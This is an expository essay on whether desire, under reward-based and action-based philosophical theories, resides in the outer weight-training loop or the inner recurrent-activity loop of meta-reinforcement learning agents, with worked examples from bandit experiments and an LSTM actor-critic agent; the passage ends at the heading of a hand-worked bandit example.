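# Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Desire: Does the Outer or the Inner Learning Loop Carry It?

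## The two learning loops and the question about desire

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an artificial neural network so that, once trained, it can itself learn new tasks quickly. It involves two learning processes. The slow one, the outer loop, uses reward to change the strengths of the network's connections over many tasks. The fast one, the inner loop, adapts the network's behaviour within a single task without changing those strengths. Some philosophers hold that desire depends on learning from reward, and such a network is a difficult case for them because both loops fit that description.

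### Reward, value and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that follows each of its actions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) explains the basics with "cliffworld", a small grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner, the goal is in the lower right, and a cliff runs along the bottom edge between them. Reaching the goal brings a reward of +50, falling off the cliff brings −100, and every other step brings −1, so a shorter route to the goal earns a higher total reward. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls off the cliff.

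The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which gives the probability of moving in each direction from each square. The value of a square is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows its policy. Value is therefore a forecast that depends on how the agent behaves, whereas reward is what the agent receives now. In Jensen's simulations, every square has a high value under the best policy, but under a random policy the squares near the cliff have low values, even close to the goal, because the agent keeps falling off.

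The agent has to learn these values from experience. The classical method relies on the reward prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(now) is the value of the square the agent is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the square it enters. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The error δ is the reward received, plus the reward now expected, minus the reward expected a moment before. After each step the agent adds a small fraction of δ to V(now).

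If all values start at zero and γ is 1, the agent's first error comes when it reaches the goal by chance from the square beside it. It expected no reward, it receives 50, and the episode ends, so δ is 50. With a learning rate of 0.05, which Jensen uses, the value of the square beside the goal rises from 0 to 2.5. In a later episode the agent steps onto that square from one whose value is still 0. Now δ = −1 + 2.5 − 0 = 1.5. The error is positive although the reward on that step was negative, because the agent's prospects have improved. Over many episodes the errors spread back from the goal towards the start and then shrink to zero. Once the square beside the goal has a value of 50 and the square before it a value of 49, the step between them gives an error of −1 + 50 − 49 = 0, so the agent learns nothing more from that step.

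Philosophers of desire took an interest in this formula because Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed in 1997 that neurons releasing dopamine fire in a similar pattern, first at an unexpected reward and later at the cue that predicts it. Jensen calls the resulting theory of dopamine well established but notes that later experiments have challenged its simplest version.

A grid this small needs only a table of values. For larger problems, engineers use a neural network, and in the "actor-critic" design one network produces both a policy and an estimate of value. The prediction error then corrects the value estimate and makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely.

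### Weights and activity

A neural network consists of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects another. The network's activity is the pattern of its units' outputs at a given moment. Activity changes with every input, while weights change only when a training algorithm updates them. Engineers call the weights frozen once training has stopped.

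In a recurrent network the activity at one step feeds into the next:

h(now) = f_θ(input, h(before))

θ stands for all the weights and h for the "hidden state", the activity that carries over. Because h holds traces of earlier inputs, two networks with identical weights can respond differently to the same input if their recent inputs differed. A network can therefore learn without changing its weights. It stores what it has learned in h and loses it when someone resets h.

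Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used this approach in 2001 for learning from correct answers. They trained a recurrent network on many related problems, giving it the right answer to each question one step late, until it could learn new problems of the same family with its weights fixed. In 2016 two groups applied the idea to learning from reward.

### Learning to learn from reward

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) describes meta-reinforcement learning as having three ingredients: a reinforcement learning algorithm trains a recurrent network, the training uses a series of related tasks, and the network's input includes its last action and the reward that followed. Reward therefore enters the system in two ways. The training algorithm uses it to compute changes to the weights, and the network receives it as a number among its inputs.

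Their simplest experiment used two-armed bandits, imaginary slot machines with two levers that each pay 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise 0. The experimenters drew new probabilities for every bandit. The network got 100 pulls on each bandit and trained on 20,000 bandits. The experimenters then froze its weights by setting the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new bandits. It still found the better lever by trying both and shifting to the one that paid. On average it lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms for such problems, but more than the Gittins index, the optimal method. These averages cover only the best five of a hundred training configurations, so the method does not always do this well. When the experimenters removed only reward from the network's inputs, it performed at chance.

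Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the general definition. A task M is a complete reinforcement learning problem with its own rewards and its own rules for what follows from what, and tasks come from a distribution p(M). The inner loop is a function f_θ. It takes D, the record of everything that has happened so far in the current task, and returns φ, the settings that govern behaviour in that task:

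φ = f_θ(D)

The outer loop looks for the θ that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E_{M∼p(M)} [ E( Σ γᵗ rₜ | f_θ, M ) ]

The sum adds up the discounted rewards over the agent's whole time on one task, which may cover several episodes. The inner expectation averages over the ways that time might go, and the outer one averages over tasks. In the recurrent version, θ is the weights and φ is the hidden state. Beck and colleagues explain that past reward has to be an input because tasks may differ in what they reward, and the agent must observe rewards to find out which task it faces.

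In *RL²*, the other group, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), describe the weights as encoding a fast learning algorithm and the network's activity as storing that algorithm's current state. They keep the hidden state between episodes of the same task and discard it between tasks. In one task, the agent must find a target in an unknown place in a maze. The best strategy is to search in the first episode and head straight for the target in the second, and only the hidden state can carry the target's location from one to the other. The objective favours this search because it counts reward over both episodes together.

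A racing game in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) shows how the two loops learn different things. Every race takes place on a track of unknown slipperiness. How to steer, when to brake and how to read the screen are the same on all tracks, so the outer loop can learn these slowly. The inner loop has only a few laps to learn how slippery the current track is. The outer loop also updates less often, making one update after the agent has had several episodes in which to adapt.

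This literature also uses "inner loop" in a wider sense. In the algorithm MAML, which Beck and colleagues present alongside the recurrent method, the inner loop is a hand-designed rule that changes the policy's weights, and the outer loop only finds good starting weights for it. Freezing every weight there would stop both loops. The question about desire is clearest for the recurrent method, where the inner loop keeps running when the weights are frozen.

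In recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, the two loops can also follow different rules, not just run at different speeds. Wang and colleagues trained a network on bandits whose payout probabilities changed slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. They fitted a textbook learning rule to the trained network's choices and found that its effective learning rate was higher in the fast-changing episodes. This makes sense because old evidence goes out of date sooner there. The researchers had not written this adjustment into the outer loop, whose own learning rate they had set at 0.001.

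### Two distinctions about desire

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) calls a desire "occurrent" when it is playing some role in a person's mind at the moment and "standing" when it is not. Someone may want new skates for two or three months but think of them only now and then; between those times the desire is standing. Some philosophers hold that only occurrent desires are real and that a so-called standing desire is just a disposition to produce them. But standing desires seem to explain some things, such as why a new tin of tea catches Nora's eye. She already had a desire to try new teas, although it was idle until she saw the tin.

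The other distinction is between intrinsic and instrumental desires. To desire something intrinsically is to want it at least partly for its own sake, and to desire it instrumentally is to want it as a means to something else. One desire can be both, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise sleep badly.

Another bandit that Wang and colleagues built shows why this matters for interpreting an agent's behaviour. It has eleven levers. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1, and the position of the good lever changes with each episode. The eleventh lever never gives more than 1 and averages 0.55, but the exact amount reveals where the good lever is. A blind guess among the first ten would bring 1.4 on average, yet the trained network pulls the eleventh lever once at the start and then stays with the lever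 that gives 5. If anything in this network can be called desire, its "desire" for the eleventh lever is instrumental, and an observer would be wrong to take the first pull as a sign of what the network values for its own sake.

Reward-based theories aim mainly at desires that are both standing and intrinsic. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains why such a theory should identify a standing desire with a lasting feature of how the reward system is organized, rather than with a momentary burst of activity in it. A burst might be enough for an occurrent desire, but people keep their standing desires while asleep or under anaesthetic. Pober compares a standing desire to the wiring between a light bulb and its switch, which is there whether or not anyone presses the switch.

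The distinction between standing and occurrent desires only loosely matches the distinction between a network's weights and its activity. Activity can keep track of which lever is better for all hundred pulls, which is a long time compared with a single pull. The weights contain everything that training has put there, including know-how, such as how to steer, that is not desire-like at all.

### Which loop counts?

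Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's reward theory of desire holds that to desire something is to treat it as a reward, that is, as something that triggers reward learning. A network that has gone through meta-reinforcement learning has two processes of reward learning, which run at different speeds and follow different rules. If desire depends on reward learning, which of the two does it depend on?

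Which loop carries desire matters fairly little on the more common action-based theory, which holds that to desire something is to be disposed to bring it about. The trained network's dispositions are the same whichever process produced them. Proponents of a learning-based theory still have to answer the question, and they can't avoid it by pointing out that the network has no feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that learning-based theories already allow for desire in a creature that can neither feel nor move, provided it can represent things and learn in the right way.

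In these experiments, "reward" is a number that a program sends to the network and the training algorithm, but nobody sends such a number to an animal. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what, if anything, the reward function corresponds to in humans. UMass Amherst's *Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium*, where de Font-Reaulx spoke in May 2026, lists the interpretation of reward among the field's foundational questions. Few published works ask which of the two loops carries desire, so most answers have to be derived from theories whose proponents had a single reward system in mind.

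The two answers differ most clearly for a trained system whose weights are frozen, as they were when Wang and colleagues tested their networks and as they commonly are when people use language models. If the outer loop carries desire, freezing the weights stops the process on which the system's desires depended. If two copies of a network have identical weights and activity, but weight updates are switched on for only one, both compute the same next action from the same input. Yet on the outer-loop answer, the copy that is still updating may have desires while the other has none, or only remnants of them.

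In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a talk at the same symposium, Butlin makes a related point about experiences that feel good or bad. If reward only changes a network's weights after the network has processed an input, it makes no difference to how the network processed that input. Butlin sees no reason to think that such experiences require continuing reinforcement learning. The point does not transfer directly to desire, because a standing desire is a matter of how a system would respond if certain things happened, and that response can include what happens after the processing. A defender of the outer loop could also compare the frozen network to a sleeper, who has desires although little learning may be going on. The two differ in that the sleeper can still learn and will resume learning without help, whereas the frozen network learns through its weights again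 only if an engineer restarts the training.

If desire depends on the inner loop, the frozen network can keep its desires, but they now depend on its receiving reward as input. Without that input, it no longer learns from reward at all. Some of these desires would also be very short-lived. Resetting the hidden state erases any preference the network has formed about a particular bandit, so a desire for the left lever would last a hundred pulls at most. Only tendencies that the network brings to every bandit could outlast the reset, and those are stored in the weights, which the outer loop set.

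A theorist might instead hold that both loops carry desire. A network still in training could then have two sets of desires at once, and freezing its weights would end only one of them. In the 2016 experiments both loops received the same reward, so the two sets would at least have had the same source. But the design would also allow an engineer to give the loops different rewards, by sending one number to the training algorithm and another to the network's input.

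## Choosing a test for desire

Judging whether the outer or the inner loop carries desire requires a way to recognize desire in a network. Someone who wants tea will usually make some, enjoy the thought of it, keep thinking about it and judge it a good idea. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects a creature could lack and still want tea. Some identify desire with the common cause of these effects rather than with any one of them.

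### Desire as a disposition to act

Since Hume, most philosophers have assumed that desire is essentially a motivational state. In their *Introduction* to *The Nature of Desire*, Lauria and Deonna (2017) call this the main dogma about desire and add that its adherents rarely defend it in detail. Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get" shows the view's appeal. Proponents describe desire as a disposition to act, rather than as action, because people do not pursue everything they want. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Janet craves a mango but has run out and is not willing to go shopping, though she would get one if it were more convenient.

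The simplest version of the theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, counts too many dispositions as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but she does not want to. Michael Smith and others therefore define desiring something as being disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe answered with the case of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will lead to a double fault, and who then serves that way out of nervousness. The player fits Smith's definition without wanting to double fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau can deal with this case because they define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action, and causing double faults is not part of the function of a belief about them.

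Warren Quinn's Radioman, from 1993, is a harder case for the view that a disposition to act is enough for desire. Radioman turns on every radio he comes across, but he takes no pleasure in it and can give no reason for it, such as wanting to hear music. On this view he desires to turn on radios, and Quinn's intuition is that he does not.

Philosophers disagree about why Radioman lacks the desire to turn on radios. Oddie and Friedrich, in the collection that Lauria and Deonna introduce, think he lacks it because he sees nothing good in turning them on. Arpaly and Schroeder think he lacks it because a disposition to act does not make something a reward for him. Pober mentions a variant that is awkward for Arpaly and Schroeder's explanation. Suppose Radioman's reward system produced the right kind of learning signal whenever a radio came on, and nothing else about him changed. On the reward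 theory he would now have the desire, although he would still feel nothing and have no reason to offer. Pober leaves the variant for other work, but it suggests that Quinn's case is evidence against equating desires with bare dispositions to act, and not evidence for a theory based on learning.

According to a review of Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his own strongest objection is simpler. Intentions and habits also move people to act, so the power to cause action cannot be what sets desires apart. A network that keeps pulling the left lever may likewise have only a habit.

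Some critics also find the action-based theory too narrow. People can apparently want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do. A defender can reply that these are wishes, not desires.

### Desire as what drives learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske connected desire with reinforcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a creature's desires determine which states of affairs will drive its reward-based learning. For instance, a rat will readily learn to press a bar for water when it is thirsty, but will learn very little once it has drunk its fill. Dretske did not develop this idea into a complete theory of desire, and Lauria and Deonna list the same book among those that treat desire as essentially motivational. It may be fair to describe the book as linking desire to both reinforcement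 and motivation, since the rat learns a way of acting.

Schroeder used the connection to define desire. On his definition, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. He later defended this view, the reward theory, with Arpaly. In an example of theirs that Pober quotes, Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back as his partner approaches, the partner smiles, and the dance goes on smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, the smile, or what it signifies, was a reward for him. He probably wants the smile as an instance of something he wants for its own sake, such as his partner's approval. Philosophers call such a desire a realizer desire.

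Nobody acquires the concept of desire by studying reinforcement, so this definition needs a defence. Schroeder defends it with a method called natural kindism, which, as Pober describes it, begins with the causal role that people already associate with a mental state. For desire, the central part of that role is causing intentional action. The next step is to find out what in the brain plays the role. If a single kind of system does so in all humans, and perhaps in other species, then desires are states of that system, and their nature is whatever science finds it to be. If no single kind plays the role, then under this method scientists should drop the concept from their explanations. Paul Griffiths reached a similar conclusion about emotion. He argued that basic emotions such as anger have one type of neural basis and "higher" emotions have another, so emotion is at best two kinds.

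Schroeder proposes that desire is the system of dopamine-releasing cells in the midbrain. In the model that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes, the cortex represents outside objects, the hypothalamus represents the body's needs, and both sets of representations send signals to these cells, which broadcast a reward signal to much of the brain. In the striatum, which helps select movements, this reward signal influences the current action and builds habits over time. It also directs thought and normally causes pleasure. Schroeder picks this system because it is the common cause of so many of desire's familiar effects. He calls desires reward-learning mechanisms because the system's output causes reward learning.

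Other work supports the link with learning. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes dopamine neurons as sending a global reward signal to the striatum and frontal cortex, and identifies the signal's teaching component with reward prediction error. Tan (2019), in *Can Machines Have Desires?*, defends Schroeder's theory and argues that it allows actor-critic models to have desires. Tan cites a 2001 experiment in which Bao, Chan and Merzenich played rats a tone and then stimulated their midbrain dopamine areas. The rats' auditory cortex reorganized to process that tone better, but not when the experimenters blocked dopamine receptors there. This is good evidence that dopamine can cause learning, but the rats were learning to hear a tone, and connecting that to what they want requires a further argument.

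People who use this method can reach different conclusions. Carolyn Morillo had already applied it to the same dopamine system in 1990 and concluded that desires are episodes of pleasure, because she took the release of dopamine to be pleasure itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as evidence against this that rats that have lost the system can still enjoy tastes, and that some drugs cause pleasure without acting through it. Schroeder considers pleasure one of the system's effects.

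For Schroeder, a standing desire is the lasting organization of the reward system that lets representations of the desired thing, if they occur, contribute to the dopamine signal. On this view, a parent's desire for a child's welfare can stay equally strong while mood and tiredness change how much the parent does about it. A theorist who measures a desire by its power over action has more trouble saying that the desire's strength has stayed the same.

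Schroeder insists on lasting organization, so he counts the desire for food, which comes and goes, as merely instrumental. On his account, people intrinsically want to keep blood sugar, salt and so on at their set points. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it a stretch to say that this is all a hungry child intrinsically wants when reaching for a roll. The reviewer also objects to Schroeder's use of the word "reward". In ordinary speech a reward is something a person has deserved or worked for, whereas in experimental psychology it is anything that reinforces behaviour. Schroeder argues from the nature of reinforcement to the nature of reward, and from there to the nature of desire. If the two senses differ, the second step fails, and he has a theory of reinforcement but not of desire.

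### Wanting without liking

Kent Berridge's research has been useful to Schroeder but also threatens the theory. In an experiment that Tan recounts, Berridge and Valenstein electrically stimulated the lateral hypothalamus of rats. The rats sought food and ate, but they did not lick their paws or move their tongues rhythmically, as rats do when they enjoy a taste. Berridge distinguishes "liking", which is pleasure, from "wanting" (technically, incentive salience), which makes a thing attractive and worth pursuing whether or not it gives pleasure.

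Tan also reports a 1991 study by Lamb and colleagues of heroin addicts in hospital. The addicts would press a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for 3.75 milligrams of morphine, though the dose gave them no pleasure and they rated it as worthless. They would not do it for salt water. Tan infers that something can be a reward without being pleasant. But the evidence that the dose was a reward is that the addicts worked for it, and an action-based theorist could cite that too.

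So far this supports Schroeder against Morillo, but Berridge's interpretation of dopamine threatens Schroeder's view. Berridge thinks the dopamine system carries wanting and, as Pober notes, does not think the relevant structures compute expected and received reward at all. If he is right, natural kindism might well identify desire with incentive salience, and a test for desire should then look mainly at what attracts a creature and moves it to act, rather than at learning. The reviewer of *Three Faces of Desire* adds that the dopamine signal responds to novelty and uncertainty as well as to reward, and that 14 percent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire at unpleasant stimuli such as pain, at least when there seems to be some prospect of controlling them.

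Pober's solution is to define the reward system by its inputs, outputs and computations, and to leave open which parts of the brain implement it. This also makes the theory easier to apply to artificial networks, which have no dopamine but can compute a prediction error.

Carruthers (2025) argues in *Pleasure and Desire* that pleasure and displeasure play a part in nearly all decision making, and that many philosophers confuse affective desires with goals. If he is right, a system that only learned and pursued goals would lack an important form of desire. But it is hard to see how experimenters would test either loop for pleasure, whereas they can measure learning, expectation and action.

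### Received or expected reward

Arpaly and Schroeder link desire to received reward. Pober agrees with them that desires are states of the reward system but links desire to expected reward instead. In Haas's coffee example from *Reinforcement learning*, perhaps only drinking the coffee is rewarding, but grinding the beans has value as a step towards drinking it.

Two examples illustrate the disagreement. Marge has never eaten frog legs, and the thought of them disgusts her. She tries them at a dinner party to avoid upsetting her host, loves them, and orders them on later occasions. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one on a whim, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Marge got a reward that her reward system had not predicted, so its prediction error was positive. Homer's reward system predicted a reward that he did not get, so its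 error was negative.

On the original theory, Marge desired frog legs before she had tasted them, while Homer had not desired a Milky Way since childhood. Pober thinks most of us would say the opposite: Homer badly wanted that bar, and Marge came to want frog legs only after trying them. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge may always have desired things that taste like chicken without knowing that frog legs do, and that Homer may have desired a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would provide it. Pober grants that this reply is available and does not rest the case for the revised theory on intuitions about Marge and Homer. The reply implies that people are often wrong about what they desire, which Schroeder is happy to accept.

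"Expect" has a narrow meaning here. Marge's expectation that she would hate frog legs was a belief. Homer's watering mouth was a sign of a different kind of expectation, which the reward system computes, and Pober counts only this kind as desire. Someone may therefore believe that exercise will be rewarding without desiring it.

Pober uses a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues to explain how such expectations form. Monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the left of two levers when a light blinked. As they learned the task, their dopamine neurons came to respond to the light instead of the juice. In the formula for δ, the unexpected juice raises r, the reward just received, whereas the light raises V(next), the reward that the monkey can now expect. According to Pober, a monkey desires juice if its reward system has the standing tendency to treat learned cues for juice as a basis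 for a learning signal. The light triggers this desire but is not itself what the monkey desires.

The main argument for the revision is that a desire typically leads someone to try to get a thing, so it has to be active before the thing arrives. The system registers received reward only when the monkey has the juice, which is too late to cause the lever press. Expected reward rises when the light comes on, while the monkey can still press the lever. Occurrent desires must therefore be activity in the part of the system that deals with expected reward. Because Pober takes an occurrent desire to be a standing desire that something has switched on, standing desires must belong to that part too.

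The first half of this argument is convincing. The second half depends on its last premise, which the original theory gives some reason to doubt. Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire*, hold that intrinsic desires commonly, but not necessarily, cause impulses to act. They could say that what a creature finds rewarding determines what it learns to expect, and that these expectations then drive its actions. The monkey's desire for juice would cause today's lever press through what the monkey learned from drinking juice yesterday. This keeps the theory consistent, but it makes desire a more distant cause of action than most people take it to be. And if Marge did desire frog legs before the dinner party, that desire had never caused her to do anything.

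Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected the expected-reward view because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Their objection draws on the idea that beliefs and desires have opposite "directions of fit". A belief should change to match the world, whereas the world should change to match a desire. Arpaly and Schroeder see no such problem with received reward, because a thing becomes a reward for the creature when the system registers it as one, so the system can't be wrong about it.

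Pober replies with a distinction from the philosopher Bence Nanay between what a state represents and how its owner uses it. Suppose someone both believes and desires that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow. The belief and the desire have the same content, which tomorrow's weather will make true or false. If the morning is overcast, the person should give up the belief but, to satisfy the desire, use a weather-controlling machine if there is one. Belief and desire differ in how they are used, so a prediction could be a desire if the creature uses it in the right way.

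This refutes the claim that nothing true or false can be a desire. It is less clear whether creatures use reward predictions as desires. Homer's expectation helped cause him to unwrap and eat the Milky Way, as a desire would. When the bar disappointed him, the error signal lowered that same expectation to match the facts, which is how one treats a belief. Philosophers sometimes call states with both directions of fit "besires", and Pober may have to accept that desires are besires.

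The two theories also differ over addiction. On Pober's account of the neuroscience, drugs make the reward system permanently overestimate how rewarding the drug will be. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the extra pull as additional to the addict's desire, and conclude that the addict is less to blame than someone whose desire alone was that strong. On Pober's theory, the inflated expectation is part of the desire, so this excuse fails, though others may succeed. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Arpaly and Schroeder's *In Praise of Desire* also raises a difficulty about addiction for the original theory, because artificially stimulating the dopamine signal can make the intrinsic desire for a drug grow uncontrollably.

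### Four tests

Each of these theories can be turned into a test for desire. For the action-based theory, the action test is whether the state causes behaviour that tends to bring about the thing desired. Pober holds that desires typically cause action, and so also expects them to pass this test. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that desires commonly pass it but need not.

The learning test comes from Schroeder's work and from Arpaly and Schroeder's, with Dretske as a forerunner. By this test, an agent desires something if representing it as obtained contributes to a signal that drives reward learning. A fully trained monkey's dopamine neurons do not respond to the juice, because the reward received and the reward expected cancel out. The juice still contributes, since without it the prediction error would be negative. If the test required a response rather than a contribution, it would imply that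 the monkey lost its desire for juice as soon as it learned how to get it.

Pober's theory leads to the expectation test, which checks whether a cue for a thing raises the reward the system expects. The cue has to be for that thing in particular, because expected reward is a single number, and we can't tell from that number alone what the creature expects. If the sight of coffee beans raises it, the creature might be looking forward to drinking coffee or to grinding the beans. Pober therefore requires a real association in the brain between the cue and the thing desired.

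A state passes the persistence test, which concerns standing desires, if it lasts while the desired thing is absent and the creature is not pursuing it. Schroeder and Pober both need desires to pass, and an action-based theorist can agree that they do, because dispositions also last. Philosophers who think that only occurrent desires are real would reject the test. The test cannot identify desires by itself, since beliefs and habits also persist, and none of these theories sets a minimum duration.

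The first three tests give different results for the characters in the examples:

| Case | Action test | Learning test | Expectation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioman and radios | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Marge and frog legs, before her first bite | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Homer and the Milky Way, before his bite | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The trained monkey and juice | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Marge fails the action test even though she takes a bite, because she does it for her host's sake.

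### Applying the tests to two learners

Schroeder describes a brain in which one dopamine signal both drives learning and helps select the current action, so he never had to say which role matters more when different processes fill them. Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning separates these roles, because the outer loop's error signal drives learning but has no direct part in choosing the next action.

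The action test favours neither loop, because a lever pull depends on both the weights and the activity, and the action-based theory has no rule for dividing up a joint cause.

The learning test requires a signal that drives reward learning, and two kinds of reward learning may involve two such signals. According to a review of *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder leaves the exact nature of reward to mathematical theories of reinforcement learning. This does not settle which signal counts, because engineers describe both loops as reinforcement learning. The test also requires that the system represent the thing as obtained. A training algorithm receives its reward number from a program whether or not anything in the network represents what the reward was for. Tan argues that actor-critic models do represent things as rewards, but this leaves open which of the two learning processes uses the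 representation.

Pober's theory has a different gap. It defines a desire as a standing tendency to treat cues as the basis for a learning signal. A cue can raise the reward that a network expects within a task while the network's weights are frozen, which seems to pass the expectation test. But if the rise in expectation changes the network's next action and teaches it nothing, it is unclear whether Pober should count it. The theory also doesn't specify whether the learning must be slow and lasting or could take place in the network's activity.

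Natural kindism also allows that neither loop carries desire. If one process teaches and another motivates, and the two have little in common, then no single natural kind plays desire's role in the network, just as no single kind corresponds to emotion in Griffiths's account. How much the loops have in common depends on how finely one classifies them. Arpaly and Schroeder require only that a natural kind be useful to scientists for explanation, prediction and control at the relevant level. "Reward learning" could be one such kind and include both loops, even if changes in weights and changes in activity are separate kinds at a lower level.

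## Tracing where reward acts in a meta-trained agent

To apply the learning and expectation tests to a network, we need to know where reward enters it and what reward changes there. *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and six colleagues, describes an agent's wiring and training in detail and compares the agent with animals, which makes it a good one to trace. The agent closely resembles the network from the 2016 bandit experiments, but the 2018 paper proposes it as a model of part of the brain.

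### The agent

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which helps with planning and decisions, track recent actions and rewards and the value of the available options. On the standard theory, dopamine carries a prediction error that changes the connections between neurons. The brain therefore seems to have two systems for learning from reward, one that works through activity and one that works through connections. Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggest that dopamine, over many related tasks, trains the connections of the prefrontal cortex until the region can learn from reward through its activity alone. Dopamine would then drive the outer loop, and prefrontal activity would carry the inner loop.

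Their agent is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose units hold on to information by default. It has 48 units in most of the simulations. At each step it receives the current observation, its own last action and the reward that followed. Its outputs are a probability for each available action and a single number, V, which estimates future reward. Each unit has a memory cell, c, which it updates as follows:

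c(now) = f · c(before) + i · new

Here "new" is a number that the unit computes from the current inputs and the network's activity at the previous step. The unit uses the same information to compute the gates f and i, which lie between 0 and 1. The gate f sets how much the cell keeps, and i sets how much it lets in. A reward can therefore enter the memory as content and also affect what else the cell keeps or lets in. The size of each effect depends on the weights.

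### Following one reward

Suppose the agent pulls the left lever of a bandit and gets a reward of 1. The environment's reward function, the part of the program that determines the reward for each action, produces this number, and the program then uses it twice.

One copy of the reward goes into the network as an input on the next step. It changes the memory cells, which in turn change the action probabilities and V. Wang and Kurth-Nelson looked for these effects in a simulation of an experiment in which monkeys chose between two targets for juice. With the weights frozen, some of the network's units encoded the last action, some the last reward, and some the value of the choice, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex did. These correlations show that the network's activity carries information about reward, but not that the network uses all of that information.

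The other copy goes to the training algorithm, which waits until the agent has finished a stretch of 100 to 300 steps, depending on the task, before it computes prediction errors and changes the weights. In their 2016 two-armed bandit experiments, Wang and colleagues set both this stretch and the episode at 100 pulls, so no weight changed before an episode ended. Even during training, then, any shift towards the better lever within an episode came from the inner loop rather than from weight changes. Freezing the weights makes this easier to demonstrate but doesn't change how the network adapts to each bandit.

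The table lists the places where reward acts and what happens to each when the weights are frozen.

| Place | During training | With frozen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's reward function | Determines the reward for each action | Still does |
| Reward input | Brings the last reward into the network | Still does |
| Hidden state | Holds traces of earlier rewards in the episode | Still does |
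| Value output | Gives the training algorithm a forecast of future reward | The network still computes it, but nothing uses it |
| Prediction error | Compares the rewards received with the forecast | Gone, unless an experimenter calculates it |
| Weight update | Changes the connections | Gone |

In this design, the agent does not use its estimate of future reward, V, to choose actions, so the entry for the value output may be surprising. V and the action probabilities are separate outputs of the same units, and V does not feed back into the network. An engineer could therefore remove the value output from the frozen network without changing its choices. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* (Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 designs for such networks, half of which had no value output.

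Information about value can still be present in the units that choose the action. Tuzsus and colleagues tested their best design, an LSTM with noisy computations, on four-lever bandits whose payoffs drifted over 300 trials. They froze the weights and estimated V from the hidden activity. The estimate correlated almost perfectly with the last reward (r = 0.97), and the networks were much more likely to switch levers when the estimate was low (r = −0.80). These correlations could arise because a low V makes the network switch, or because a disappointing payoff lowers V and separately causes the switch.

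### How reward changes the weights

The training algorithm is the version of actor-critic learning that Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. For each step t it first adds up the rewards that followed, discounting later ones, and uses the network's own forecast for whatever lies beyond the end of the stretch:

R(t) = r(t) + γr(t+1) + … + γᵏ⁻¹r(t+k−1) + γᵏV(t+k)

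The prediction error is the difference between this total and what the network had forecast:

δ(t) = R(t) − V(t)

With k = 1 this is the familiar formula, r + γV(next) − V(now). With a longer stretch, a single reward counts towards the errors for all the earlier steps in it as well as its own. The algorithm then moves the weights in this direction:

δ(t)∇log π(t) + β_v δ(t)∇V(t) + β_e ∇H(t)

π(t) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would most quickly raise the quantity after it. The first term makes actions that turned out better than forecast more likely in similar circumstances, and the second corrects the forecast. H measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the actions, and raising it keeps the network from settling on one action too early. Reward does not appear in this last term, so even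 the outer loop is not purely a matter of reward. The constants β_v and β_e set how much the second and third terms count, and both are 0.05 in most of the simulations.

"Similar circumstances" includes the network's memory of the episode so far. The algorithm works backwards through the stretch to compute how earlier activity contributed to each output. If remembering an early reward helped the network choose well later, the update adjusts the connections to improve its memory for such rewards. The outer loop thus produces an inner loop by using reward to improve how the network handles reward as an input.

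The size of the step depends on the learning rate, η. Mnih and colleagues add up the directions for the whole stretch into a total, G, and change each weight by

η · G / √(g + ε)

where g is a running average of G² and ε is a small constant. Dividing by the square root means that a weight moves by roughly η when G is about as large as it usually is. Wang and Kurth-Nelson set η at 0.00005 for their simulation of changing payoffs. Most of their other simulations used 0.0007, which is still small. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), which modifies the design so that some modules learn by prediction while the policy learns from reward, the rate is again 0.00005.

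### A bandit worked by hand

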